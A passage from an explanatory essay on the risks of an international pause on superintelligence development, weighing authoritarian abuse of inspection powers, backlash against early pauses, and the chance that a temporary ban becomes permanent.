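**Lasting authoritarian control.** Officials given powers to enforce a pause could use them against journalists or political opponents, and might not give them up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some of this danger, but think superintelligence creates far more, because between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit the inspectors' authority and require several countries to share it.

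Their reply is good if someone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, as Yudkowsky believes, its owners would not become dictators, and the comparison would have to rest on the danger of extinction. Past inspections offer some reassurance. According to Scher, regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and nobody regards those plants as instruments of tyranny. Monitoring researchers' computers and conversations would be much easier to abuse, and monitoring everyone's would be worse still.

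If governments paused too early, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another when it was needed. Ignored warnings could have the same effect if no disaster followed. Bostrom also worries about badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing danger, and about campaigns that radicalise some people and lead AI companies to unite against their critics.

So far, unheeded warnings do not seem to have discredited the cause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, more than a thousand AI company employees were asking for ways to slow down, and legislators in two countries had proposed bans. Support would be harder to keep if governments imposed a pause. If the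 pause worked, nothing terrible would happen, and many people would take that as evidence that it had been unnecessary. Barnett thinks acting early is still better, since nobody can identify the last safe moment beforehand. Bourgon would begin with smaller agreements that are useful in themselves, such as one between the United States and China to stop companies publishing models with dangerous abilities.

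A temporary pause could become permanent. Politicians might extend it each time it was due to end, because the danger of lifting it would be immediate and the benefits would come later. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers would also tend to be healthy and not very old, so they would have less personal need for the benefits to come soon. He thinks a pause is most likely to become permanent under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, since no country could go ahead and show the others that it was safe.

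Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that governments had slowed it to a crawl out of exaggerated fear, and he called the lost benefits a tragedy, although he wants a much stricter halt for superintelligence. A superintelligence treaty could guard against similar losses by expiring unless its members voted to renew it. But a known end date would give every country a reason to prepare to race when it expired.

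Critics of a ban sometimes argue both that it could not last and that it might never end. These fears are in tension, because the falling cost of computing makes a ban hard to enforce and therefore unlikely to last for ever. In the worst case, a ban would last for decades, while people died of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, and then fail when somebody secretly built a superintelligence knowing no more about how to control it than people do now.
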